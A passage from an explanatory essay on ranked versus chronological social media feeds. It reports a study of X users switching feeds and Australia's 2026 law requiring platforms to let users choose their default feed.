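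| | Chronological users moved to the ranked feed | Ranked-feed users moved to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Party loyalty and hostility to the other party | No significant change | No significant change |
| Well-being | No significant change | No significant change |

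People who started using the ranked feed engaged more but felt no better or worse for it. This result counts against using engagement as a measure of benefit, but it also doesn't support critics who expect the chronological feed to make people happier.

The ranked feed also departed from what users had asked for when they chose which accounts to follow. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one, which had more posts from entertainers and political activists. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Following a newspaper is a fairly clear request to see its posts, though some users may have been glad of the change.

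The political results suggest that a ranked feed can influence whom people follow, so a list of followed accounts may not be a record of independent choices. Chronological users who moved to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would now contain about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of similar users who had never moved. Switching the ranking off wouldn't undo this, because they would still be following the new accounts. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no change in their views.

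The researchers acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in ways they couldn't observe, such as how much control people like to have over their feeds. But if the explanation is right, a user who chooses the chronological feed after years on the ranked one has a list of followed accounts that the ranking helped shape. That list would look the same whether the ranking introduced her to people she is glad to have found or changed her tastes.

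### Australia puts the question to everyone

Australia is about to make platforms ask their users which feed they want. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), a government statement from September, says that platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports, though the opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

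The government's statement doesn't mention chronological order, though some coverage, including *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026), called the plan a move to chronological defaults. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the second option determines which accounts supply the posts but not the order in which they appear. A platform might still be able to rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement, which would put the sister's angriest post above her holiday photographs. The government is consulting on the detailed rules and has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law.

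Hutchinson reports that Meta and other platforms have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one. The drop in engagement doesn't show that the claim was insincere, because someone who wants to spend less time on her phone would welcome that result.

The rule does fix one defect in the evidence. Most people on X's ranked feed had never chosen it, just as many employees in the pension studies had never chosen whether to save. The rule makes everyone choose, and the choice then has to last from one visit to the next. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return users to the recommendations next time, so users have to make the same choice at every visit, often when they are tired.

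Whether she chooses well depends on what she knows. Most users have years of experience with a ranked feed and little with the alternative, so to answer a notification they must compare a feed they know with one they have to imagine. Nielsen thinks people can't answer that kind of question. A platform could let them try each feed for two weeks before asking. They would then have much of the information that a considered preference requires, and some distance from any particular post.

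Even then, they would be choosing between only two feeds. The cyclist might want recommendations about gardening and bicycle repair, everything her sister posts, and strangers' views on the bridge only in the week before a council vote. If the notification lets her choose only between all the system's recommendations and just the accounts she follows, her answer will show which one she dislikes less.
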